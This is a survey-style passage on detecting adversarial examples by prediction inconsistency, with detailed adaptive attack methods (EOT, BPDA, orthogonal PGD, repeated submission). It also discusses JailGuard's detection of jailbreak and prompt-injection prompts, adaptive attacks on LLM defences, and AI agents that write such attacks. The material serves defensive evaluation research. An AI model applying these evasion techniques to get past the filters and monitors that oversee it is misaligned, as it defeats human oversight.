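Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, but early adversarial audio examples rarely transferred between automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, so comparing recognisers looked like a promising way to detect them. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports that targeted examples made on DeepSpeech 2 failed even on copies that differed only in the random seed used in training. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, a 2020 survey, found that most attempts to transfer optimised attacks had failed. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) suggests that the examples overfit the model they were made on, and that recognisers differ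 from one another more than image classifiers do.

Some researchers disputed that this was a property of speech. A 2021 survey, *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, argued that gradient attacks could be made to transfer. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) showed that targeted examples do transfer to a newer group of recognisers, including Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. These models first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts (self-supervised learning). Olivier and colleagues varied the parts of the training and found that this step was the main cause of the transfer.

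In studies from 2026, whether adversarial examples transfer between speech recognisers depends on the pair of models. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), changes to audio made using one self-supervised recogniser raised the word error rate of another from 2% to as much as 19%, but had no useful effect on Whisper, which has a different design and learned from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports transfer in the other direction, from a small version of Whisper to larger ones and to Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. That attack alters features of the speech and then generates new audio from them, which people still transcribed with only 5.5% of words wrong. *TransferBreaker* (2026) notes that many companies adapt a public recogniser to their own needs, so an attacker can prepare examples on the public original.

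The old claim that audio examples don't transfer is therefore out of date, at least for self-supervised models. But the two 2026 experiments measured how many words the second recogniser got wrong, and a detector like MVP-EARS would still flag the input if the two recognisers made different mistakes. To evade it, an attack has to make both recognisers output nearly the same wrong sentence, which makes Olivier and colleagues' targeted transfer the more serious result. An operator would do better to pair Whisper with Wav2Vec2 than to pair Wav2Vec2 with HuBERT, though that helps only against an attacker who can't optimise against both.

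*From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) describes a detector that uses copies of the victim network saved during training instead of a second recogniser. For DeepSpeech 2, it used one copy saved after each of the 70 passes through the training data. It caught 95.7% of successful examples from SMACK, an attack that changes the rhythm and intonation of speech, while wrongly rejecting 1% of clean recordings. SMACK had evaded earlier defences, but it was not designed to evade this one.

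### Language models

A clean recording has a correct transcript, and a speech recogniser should produce something close to it every time, but a prompt to a language model usually has no single correct response. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, nonetheless built a detector that looks for disagreement between a model's responses to altered copies of a prompt. It targets prompts that try to make a model produce content it would normally refuse, or follow instructions that an outsider has slipped into its input. They reasoned that such attacks depend on exact wording, so small alterations should often make them fail, while a model can still answer an ordinary question that contains a few typing errors.

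JailGuard makes eight altered copies of each prompt. It may insert stray punctuation, insert placeholder text (mostly into sentences full of repeated words), or translate the prompt into another language and back. The model answers all eight copies, and the detector turns each answer into a vector by averaging standard vectors for its words. It then computes the cosine similarity $S_{i,k}$ between every two answers, and scales each answer's similarities so that they add up to one:

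$$Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{i,k}}{\sum_m S_{i,m}}$$

The score for two answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their similarity profiles, which is zero when the profiles are identical:

$$D_{i,j} = \sum_k Q_i(k) \log \frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}$$

JailGuard flags the prompt if any pair of answers scores 0.02 or more. It also flags the prompt if the model refuses every copy, since eight refusals would otherwise look like perfect agreement.

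Suppose someone asks whether Antarctica is at the North Pole or the South Pole, and JailGuard compares three answers instead of eight, to keep the arithmetic short. Two answers are identical, and the third has a similarity of 0.9 to each of them. The profiles are (0.345, 0.345, 0.310) for the first two and (0.321, 0.321, 0.357) for the third. The divergence is about 0.005, so the prompt passes. If the third answer is just as correct but is worded differently, so that its similarity is only 0.6, the divergence rises to 0.11 and JailGuard flags the harmless question.

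The similarities here are invented, but Zhang and colleagues report that this happened with a question about Antarctica. More than 70% of the altered copies got the same answer. When the researchers generated more copies, a few answers had the same content but very different wording, and the divergence reached 0.11.

Some prompts get different responses however carefully the detector alters them. A request for names for a friendly Telegram group, for example, gets different names every time, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. The divergence then mostly measures how open the question is. Removing the randomness would help only in part, since the altered copies are different prompts and may still lead to different names. The detector could also run the unaltered prompt several times and subtract the normal variation, but this requires more queries. Zhang and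 colleagues suggest filtering out such open questions beforehand.

The score can also miss real disagreement. Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so "south, not north" and "north, not south" get the same average vector.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on GPT-3.5 with 4,000 successful attacks and 6,000 harmless prompts. It detected 86.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the harmless prompts. They also tested it on MiniGPT-4, which takes images as well as text. For this test they rotated the image, blurred it or reduced its colours. JailGuard detected 88.3% of the attacks, and the published precision implies a false positive rate of about 21%. Both results probably overstate JailGuard's accuracy somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mix of alterations using 70% of the same data.

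These false positive rates are much higher than those of most image detectors. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, only about 6% of JailGuard's alarms on text would be real. Using more copies doesn't solve the problem, because a single unusual pair of answers can raise an alarm. Going from 2 copies to 32 raised the detection rate on a sample of the text prompts from 66% to 100%, but for most versions of the detector, overall accuracy peaked at 6 to 14 copies and then declined. A more capable model may help. On 100 attacks, switching to GPT-4o improved detection by 2% to 13%, depending on the type of alteration, but Zhang and colleagues give no false positive rate for that test.

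*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also alters copies of a prompt, but it combines the model's responses by a vote, so it serves mainly to choose a safe answer rather than to test for disagreement. In their own adaptive test, JailGuard's designers found that detection fell by no more than six percentage points, but they tested only one part of the method and did not try to make the responses agree.

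## What the successful attacks have in common

The attacks on these detectors differ in detail, but most solve the same problem. The table compares the main cases. "Stopped" means the system either flagged an adversarial example or labelled it correctly. For some speech results, the table gives the AUC instead.

| Detector | What varies | How it scores disagreement | Best result, static attack | Result, adaptive attack | Distortion the adaptive attack needed |
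|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (CIFAR-10) | Which units are on | Variance of the probabilities | 95% stopped | 2% stopped | About 5 times as much |
| Feature squeezing (CIFAR-10) | Detail in the image | Largest L1 distance between probabilities | 85% stopped | 0% stopped | 2.8 times as much |
| Log-odds test (CIFAR-10) | Noise on the image | Change in the gaps between logits | 99% stopped | 0% stopped | Within 8/255 |
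| Model mutation (CIFAR-10) | Random damage to the weights | Share of changed labels | 91% stopped | Not tried by the designers | Unknown |
| Specialists (MNIST) | Classes each network learned | Lack of a unanimous vote | 81% stopped | 0% stopped | 6% more |
| AmI (faces) | Strength of facial-feature neurons | Different top label | 94% stopped | 0% stopped | Within 0.01 |
| Partial recording (speech) | Length of the recording | Word error rate | AUC 94% | 0% stopped | 12% more |
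| Mel inversion (speech) | Sound rebuilt from 80 bands | Character error rate | AUC 99% or more | AUC 48% | 30 times as much |

Because the datasets and limits differ, the table is more useful for seeing what happened to each detector than for ranking them. The adaptive attack on feature squeezing was tested against an early version of the detector. The attacker used AmI only to discard failed images. Model mutation wrongly flagged 26% of clean images. Where the last column gives a limit, the attack stayed within it but may have succeeded with less.

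The table omits Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier because all its tests used adaptive attacks. The verifier stopped about 43% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10, and it was the only one of these designs whose second network had trained on examples made to fool it.

### Agreement on the wrong label

An inconsistency-based detector makes its decision from a set of predictions. For a clean photograph of a truck, nearly all of these predictions are "truck". If an attacker can alter a photograph of a frog so that it produces the same predictions, the two photographs get the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

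The attacker therefore treats every prediction the detector might collect as another classifier to fool. Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be those classifiers. They may be thinned networks, one network applied to several squeezed copies, or several separate models. The basic attack on all of them is

$$\text{minimise } \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_i(x'), t) \quad \text{with } \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$$

where $\ell$ is low when a classifier gives the target label $t$. The attacks on dropout, the specialists and the partial recording all follow this pattern. None of them has to restore the correct label anywhere or make the image look clean in any other respect.

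The attacker needs an adversarial example's predictions to agree as much as a clean image's do, which isn't always as much as possible. The attacks that beat the log-odds test therefore had to match the logits of clean images.

Static attacks misled detector designers because these attacks were not designed to keep predictions consistent. Predictions on their examples changed under dropout or blurring as a by-product of how the attacks worked. Carlini and Wagner concluded in 2017 that researchers knew of no intrinsic property separating adversarial examples from natural images.

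### Averaging over what the attacker can't predict

When the detector draws its variations at random, the attacker can't list them all. Athalye and colleagues provided the general solution in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which they called expectation over transformation (EOT). Let $T$ be the distribution from which the system draws a transformation $\tau$, such as a rotation or a pattern of noise, and let $y^*$ be the target label. The attack solves

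$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid \tau(x'))\big] \quad \text{with } \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\big[d(\tau(x'), \tau(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

The first expression is the average log-probability of the target label over all the transformations. The second limits the average distance $d$ between the altered and original images, measured after the transformation because the classifier receives the transformed image. The attacker can't compute either average exactly, so at each step the attack draws a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient for each and follows the average gradient.

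The first test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label. The transformations combined rescaling, rotation, brightness changes, noise and shifts. On new random transformations, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues also printed a plastic turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" 82 times and "turtle" twice. They had optimised the pattern on a simulation with approximate lighting, camera noise and printing errors. A detector may therefore gain little protection from keeping the exact distribution of its random changes secret if the attacker can roughly guess that distribution.

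An adversarial example generally needs a larger change to the image to survive a wider range of transformations. One that survives rotation by up to 30 degrees needs less distortion than one that must also survive shifts and rescaling. Dropout also forced attackers to make larger changes, but a defender can increase the required distortion only as far as clean images tolerate the same variation.

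### Gradients through steps that have none

Some detectors include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values or compressing the image as a JPEG. Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the step with a smooth function when computing the gradient but keeps the real step when computing the prediction. The substitute can return its input unchanged, as in the attack on quantised speech. This also works for JPEG compression, because a compressed image is close to the original. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but the attacker checks progress on the real system and can correct errors at the next iteration.

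*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied both methods to AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. The defences clean the image instead of flagging it. With JPEG compression, the agent's accuracy on 60 attacked pages was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the compression and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA. With random noise as the defence, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%, although the attacker averaged over only two draws of noise per step. Both samples are small, but the drops are much larger than the uncertainty.

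An attacker can make high-confidence examples without a gradient through the detector. These examples got past feature squeezing and, with retries, AmI. They failed against the log-odds test, so an evaluator can use them as an easy first attack but needs to try others too.

### Keeping the two objectives from cancelling

An attacker who adds the classifier's loss and the detector's score has to choose how much weight each gets. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain that this approach often fails because the search may lower the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. The search then uses part of the permitted distortion on a test the image had already passed, which they call perturbation waste. There may also be no single weight that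 suits the whole search, as with the constant in the C&W attack.

Their simpler remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one objective at a time. If the classifier does not yet give the target label, the attack takes a step against the classifier, and otherwise it takes a step against the detector.

The two steps can still undo each other when they point in nearly opposite directions. Orthogonal projected gradient descent therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other objective. Let $\nabla L$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss for the target label and $\nabla g$ the gradient of the detector's score. While the label is still wrong for the attacker, the step goes against

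$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2} \, \nabla g$$

Once the classifier gives the target label, the two gradients swap places in the formula.

In an image with only two pixels, the best step against the classifier might be (3, 4) and the best step against the detector (0, −1). The first step would raise the detector's score because its second component points in the opposite direction to the detector step. Removing that component leaves (3, 0), which still makes progress against the classifier and, if the step is small enough, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

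One of the four detectors they attacked, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, compares two classifiers, one of which receives the image through a wavelet transform that separates coarse and fine detail. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time. With the same L-infinity limit of 0.01, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the time when the detector's threshold was set for 5% false positives, and 77% of the time when it was set for 50%. The selective attack succeeded 91% of the time at the first threshold and 49% at the second.

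The orthogonal attack sometimes does worse than the selective one. Against a detector that examines the network's inner layers, it succeeded 37% of the time and the selective attack 83%, again with a limit of 0.01 and 5% false positives. Bryniarski and colleagues advise studying a defence before applying either attack to it.

A defender can also use such attacks in training. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains a detector on examples optimised against it, which is close to what the verifier does.

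### What randomness buys and what it costs

Random variation forces the attacker to find a change that works on average, and it hinders attackers who can only send queries and observe the labels. But it also gives a persistent attacker another chance with the same image. Suppose an adversarial image passes a random detector one time in six. If the attacker submits it ten times and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

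$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10} \approx 84\%$$

An attacker can resubmit the same image to a randomized detector until it passes. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. A detector with fixed randomness gives the same image the same result every time. If one in six adversarial images passes such a detector, the attacker's chance with any one image stays at 17%, however many times they submit it. The attacker has to make new images, as Carlini did against AmI.

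The 84% figure is correct only if every image has the same chance of passing. If half of the images never pass and the other half pass one time in three, the average chance is still one in six, but ten tries succeed for only 49% of images.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated submission on randomised smoothing, a classifier that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. It was less accurate under repeated submission than a version that used the same noise patterns every time. This held for every number of copies they tried, including the 100 that the method's designers had used.

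They also tested whether the randomness itself protected the classifier. Against PGD, the fixed and random versions of smoothing were equally robust with about five or more noisy copies, which suggests that the benefit comes from combining several predictions. Randomness made a larger difference to a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, which kept 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and using three matched the random version. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) also found randomness unhelpful in many defences when the attacker has full knowledge.

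These experiments concern classifiers, so they don't directly show why dropout increased the distortion an attack needed. The protection may have come from using thirty thinned networks, whether or not the defender drew new ones each time. Attacking a dropout detector with thirty fixed networks would test this.

The Nag Factor applies when an attacker can make many queries easily and without risk. Suppose instead that a service blocks an account at its third alarm. An attacker whose image passes one time in six then gets at most three tries and has a 42% chance of success. With four accounts, the attacker gets up to twelve tries and an 89% chance. At a 5% false positive rate, the rule would also block an honest user after an average of 60 images, so the service would have to count alarms over a short period.

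Blocking accounts also does little against an attacker who has a private copy of the detector and can search offline, as in the attack on AmI. If the detector is random, the attacker can't be certain that an image will pass the live system, but can test each image hundreds of times offline and submit the one that passes most often. Limits on tries are most useful when the attacker has no copy, or when every attempt is conspicuous, as at a passport gate.

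### Combining weak detectors

An attacker can choose an image that several imperfect detectors all miss, so combining detectors gives less protection than it would if their misses were independent. With independent misses, three detectors that each missed 10% of attacks would all miss the same attack only one time in a thousand.

He et al. evaded the CIFAR-10 detectors of Gong et al., Metzen et al. and Feinman et al. all at once, with changes too small to see. The combined system flagged an image if any one detector did. The attack used the highest of the three detectors' scores as the combined score, so each step worked mainly against whichever detector was closest to flagging the image or furthest past its threshold.

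Combining detectors also increases false alarms. Three independent detectors that each flag 5% of clean images would together flag about 14%, and adjusting their thresholds to reduce false alarms would let more attacks through.

Feature squeezing and the specialists, whose parts were meant to work together, did no better, but He and colleagues leave open whether some other combination might work. They advise choosing detectors that make up for one another's weaknesses and testing the whole system against an adaptive attack.

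### Why the first results looked better

Overstated results are common in research on adversarial examples. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

Many designers relied on weak attacks to test their detectors. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was meant to show that neural networks behave largely linearly, not to produce the best adversarial examples. They ask designers to use a strong iterative attack, then an adaptive one, and to test on more than MNIST.

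In one of their cases, a detector built by Hendrycks and Gimpel relied on a property of MNIST. Its edge pixels are almost always exactly zero, and attacks had changed them slightly, which produced the unusual patterns that the detector found in adversarial digits. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could have removed it on MNIST by leaving the edge pixels alone.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, which is harder to notice. The first attacks on dropout and on the partial-recording detector failed this way. One warning sign is that the attack fails even with no limit on distortion. Carlini urges researchers to find out why an attack failed before calling a defence effective.

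Lucas and colleagues test a grid of points in a one- to six-dimensional slice of the space around an image. If the grid contains adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, the defence may only be hiding its gradients. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD found 92% of the images known to be vulnerable within these slices. On a network defended with k-Winners-Take-All, it found 63%, while the grid found 95%. The check requires a deterministic system, so they want designers of random defences to publish a deterministic version as well.

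Tramèr et al. broke thirteen defences in 2020 and had to adapt their attack to each one, but their attacks on the detectors of Roth et al., Yu et al. and Yang et al. suggest some general rules. Tramèr et al. identified which part of the defence was stopping existing attacks, then chose an objective that would be low only if the attack had succeeded. Where terms in the objective conflicted, they removed terms or split the attack into stages instead of searching for better weights. They also recommend reading a defence's code, because a paper describes it imperfectly.

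A defence can get a good result because of an error in its code. SABRE, which Diallo and Patras published in 2024, filters the frequencies in an image and then reconstructs it. Carlini's *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses: Fixing 1 Line of Code Breaks Sabre* reported such an error the same year. Feng and colleagues had found similar errors in the code for Bayesian detectors. Outsiders can find these errors only if they have the code, and Carlini and Wagner could not get it for seven of the ten detectors they tested, even after asking.

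Other papers leave out the false positive rate or mention it only in a table. The problem also occurs in newer fields. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agent security use a fixed attack and don't report how often the defence blocks legitimate behaviour. Such evaluations could not reveal that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical because it also blocks 40% of normal actions.

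### Having AI systems run the attacks

Writing a good adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and most proposed defences are never tested with one. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could write these attacks. They narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 that described distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of effort, usually because it depended on outdated software. They got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

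For each defence, an AI agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to write a program that altered the images within a standard limit. An attack counted as successful if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal value. The agent worked through four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the study, failed on more of the defences at each stage.

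| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence and get predictions | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

The agent got stuck on some of the same problems as human evaluators. In one case, it replaced a step with no gradient with an invented gradient unrelated to the classifier. When a defence gave misleading gradients, the agent never found the right correction. Old code was another obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework.

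The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. These models are more than a year old, so the figures are a lower bound on what agents can do today. An agent's failure to break a defence is also weak evidence that the defence works, for the same reason that a human's failure is.

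AI systems have since begun to design attacks as well as run them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new algorithms for attacking language models. These algorithms outperformed earlier ones and worked across different models and tasks.

Defences for language models have repeated much of the history of image detectors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve of these defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress will be harder for language models than it was for small changes to images, because it is less clear what counts as a successful attack.

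*AutoDojo* (2026) used a language model to adapt attacks to ten defences for AI agents. In these attacks, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Some defences still gave protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model. The attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague.

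## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the gap in difficulty between refusing a suspicious image and labelling it correctly is smaller than it seems. Designers often turned to detection because refusing seemed much easier. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size $\epsilon$ can use it to build a classifier that withstands changes of size $\epsilon/2$, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. The proof does not depend on how the detector works, so it covers dropout, squeezing and model comparison.

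A detector here means the whole system, which either gives an image a label or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image at distance $\epsilon$ if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts the clean image and labels it correctly.
- It rejects or correctly labels every altered image within $\epsilon$ of the clean one.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. A robust classifier has to label every image within its distance correctly, with no option to reject.

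### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. The new classifier labels $\hat x$ as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts, the classifier returns the detector's label, which is correct because $\hat x$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it.
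3. The classifier returns the label of whichever accepted image it finds. That image is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, and $\hat x$ is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$, so the accepted image is at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. A robust detector accepts no wrongly labelled image in that range.

In a one-dimensional example, a clean photograph of a frog is at 0 and $\epsilon$ is 8. The detector accepts points from 0 to 1 as "frog", rejects everything between 1 and 9, and accepts points from 9 onwards as "truck". If the attacker moves the photograph to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within $\epsilon/2$ of that point, from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and outputs "frog". If the attacker moves the photograph to 5.5 instead, the search runs from 1.5 to 9.5 and finds only "truck". The guarantee therefore stops at half the detector's distance.

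Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect any two errors, because two errors can't turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

Real detectors are robust on some images and not on others. The classifier can fail only on images where the detector was not robust, so a detector that is robust on 90% of images at $\epsilon$ gives a classifier that is right on at least 90% at $\epsilon/2$. Papers seldom report this percentage, but their other figures give a lower bound on it:

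$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{clean error} + \text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate})$$

False positives count toward the bound because if the detector rejects the clean image, the search may find nothing, or only wrong labels. The bound is pessimistic because an image with several of these problems is counted in the sum once for each.

### From a classifier to a detector

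The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, a detector can check every image within $\epsilon/2$ of the one it receives. If the classifier gives them all the same label, the detector returns that label. Otherwise it rejects the image.

Suppose again that the clean frog photograph is at 0, and that the attacker moves it to 8. The detector accepts only if the classifier gives the same label everywhere from 4 to 12. The point at 4 is within $\epsilon/2$ of the clean photograph, so the classifier labels it "frog", and the detector can't accept the image as anything else.

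This direction lowers clean accuracy. The detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives the same label to every image around it, so if the classifier is right on 95% of clean images and 72% of attacked ones, the construction guarantees that the detector is right on only 72% of clean images. Palumbo and colleagues built their single-network detector this way, using PGD in place of the full search, which is why rejection roughly doubled the change it could withstand.

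The detector may also reject images that have hardly changed. If the classifier's label changes just beyond distance 4, the detector accepts the frog at distance 0 but rejects it at 0.1. Tramèr's definition doesn't penalise this, although a camera or file compression can cause a slight change as easily as an attacker can. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) penalises the rejection of slightly changed images. One version of its penalty for rejecting an image at distance $r$ is $(1 - r/\epsilon)^t$, which falls from 1 for an unchanged image to 0 at distance $\epsilon$. A detector that does well on this stricter measure still yields a robust classifier, but a detector built from a robust classifier can do badly on it.

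### Why the running time matters

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, the search covers about $10^{2931}$ images. A gradient method might quickly find one that the detector accepts, but this isn't guaranteed. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector for a task that has no fast, robust classifier.

Tramèr doubts that this gap helps much in practice, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on attacked test images. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one artificial task, robustness needs more data no matter how much computation is available. The construction needs no extra data because it starts from a finished detector and adds computation only when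 it classifies an image. A detector far more robust than the best classifiers would therefore show that a slow search can replace much of the training data, and nobody has found another way to replace that data with computation.

The argument is less certain than the theorem. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers have since improved through both larger networks and more training images, so computing power seems to help during training. It is unknown whether computing power can help as much after training.

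The proof also implies that limits on every classifier, however slow, apply to detectors at twice the distance. One such limit is that certain tasks force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The proof does not extend to detectors those results which show only that robust classifiers are hard to compute.

### Checking published claims

The theorem gives a quick test of whether a detector's results are believable. If a paper claims 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the theorem implies that a slow classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2021, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. Either the detector implies a breakthrough in robust classification, or the attack used to evaluate it was too weak.

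Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier somewhat or well ahead of the best available. Five of the 14 rely at least partly on inconsistent predictions. Tramèr's 2021 workshop version covered 13 detectors and found 10 implausible.

| Detector | Limit | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and density (Feinman), CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
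| Feature squeezing (Xu), ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Noise and step tests (Yu), ImageNet | L-infinity, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Log-odds test (Roth), CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hiding high-attribution pixels (Jha), ImageNet | L-infinity, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

The claimed figures are lower bounds. Most of the gaps here are modest, and the one for the noise and step tests is too small to mean much. Other kinds of detector had much larger gaps. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% for one, where the best classifier reached 30%.

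Of the 14 detectors, only the log-odds test and the attribution detector passed, but passing is weak evidence that a detector works. Adaptive attacks later reduced the log-odds test's detection rate to zero. It probably passed because its designers had run their own adaptive attack and lowered their claim as a result. By the formula above, their static results for the wide network imply a claim of 95%, which would have failed easily.

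The test can also expose weak adaptive attacks. Raghuram and colleagues attacked their own 2021 detector on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 4.0 and reported that it missed at most 19% of attacks, with 20% false positives. Since the network also misclassified 5% of clean images, these figures imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a limit of 2.0. The best classifier at that limit had reached only 10%. On MNIST, their limit of 8.9 was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

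By the same arithmetic, the verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far claims only about 30% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is entirely believable.

Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can succeed, fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those limits, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. The match is suggestive, but the theorem didn't require it, because a slow search could in principle certify far more images than current methods do.

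### Detecting an attack and answering it correctly

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection with another defence called mitigation. In their model, the defender trains a network and shows it to the attacker, who may reply with any inputs, not only slightly altered ones. A detection defence must flag the inputs if the network gets too many of them wrong. A mitigation defence may compute new answers, and must either flag the inputs or get nearly all the new answers right. Neither defence may flag ordinary inputs, and the attacker and defender both have limited computing power.

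For classification, a defender who can detect adversarial examples can also mitigate them, and vice versa. A defender with a detector can mitigate by returning the network's own answers whenever the detector raises no flag. A defender with a mitigation can detect by comparing the mitigation's answers with the network's and flagging the inputs if too many differ. This comparison works because each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigation's label is right and the network's is different, the network must be wrong.

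The second construction is an inconsistency-based detector, and the proof shows that disagreement reliably exposes an attack if the system making the second prediction is itself hard to fool. Mutated copies, squeezed images and thinned networks lacked that property.

Unlike Tramèr's construction, neither of these requires a slow search or halves the distance. But the result is easier to achieve, because a defence by mitigation can still refuse to answer, while Tramèr's classifier has to label every input.

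The equivalence fails for generation because an input can have many correct outputs, so comparing two good models would flag almost everything. This problem caused JailGuard's false alarm about Antarctica. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible, given some standard and some stronger cryptographic assumptions.

The task has questions at many levels of difficulty. A correct answer to a question at level $k$ is itself a question at level $k + \lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$ or higher, and learning to answer questions up to level $k$ takes roughly $k$ training examples. Suppose a network can answer questions up to level 10,000. An attacker starts with an easy question, feeds each answer back in as the next question, and after about 200 rounds has one that the network can't answer. Encryption hides the question's level, so a detector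 can't flag it without also flagging ordinary questions. A defender who collects on the order of 100 fresh examples can still learn to answer it correctly, without knowing that it came from an attacker.

No evidence suggests that ordinary chatbot prompts have this structure, but the example proves that a method that works for classifiers can't be extended to every generative task, however good the detector is.

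A later version of Gluch and Goldwasser's work measures computation instead of training examples. It proves that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a transferable attack, provided the stronger side has about the square of the other side's resources. A transferable attack is a source of inputs that look ordinary and fool every defender of limited size. The defence in the proof again relies on disagreement. It tosses a private coin to choose between two checks: applying a second system's test, or flagging the input if that system's label differs from the classifier's. The proof shows that a suitable second system exists but gives no practical way to train one.

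### Secrets and limited attackers

Tramèr's theorem concerns detectors for which no image within $\epsilon$ of the original input is both accepted and wrongly labelled. A defender may be content with a weaker guarantee, that no realistic attacker can find such images even if they exist.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs an example using digital signatures. A signature is a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given input, though anyone can check it with a public key. Each genuine input carries a signature, and the system rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters an input must forge a new signature, which would take an impractical amount of computing. With unlimited computing power, the attacker could try every possible signature until one worked.

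The underlying classifier in this example remains easy to fool, so detection is much easier than classification here. The theorem doesn't apply because the slow search in its second step could find forgeries that the attacker can't. Garg and colleagues also constructed a task where a classifier that can't reject inputs is almost always right against realistic attackers but no better than guessing against unlimited ones.

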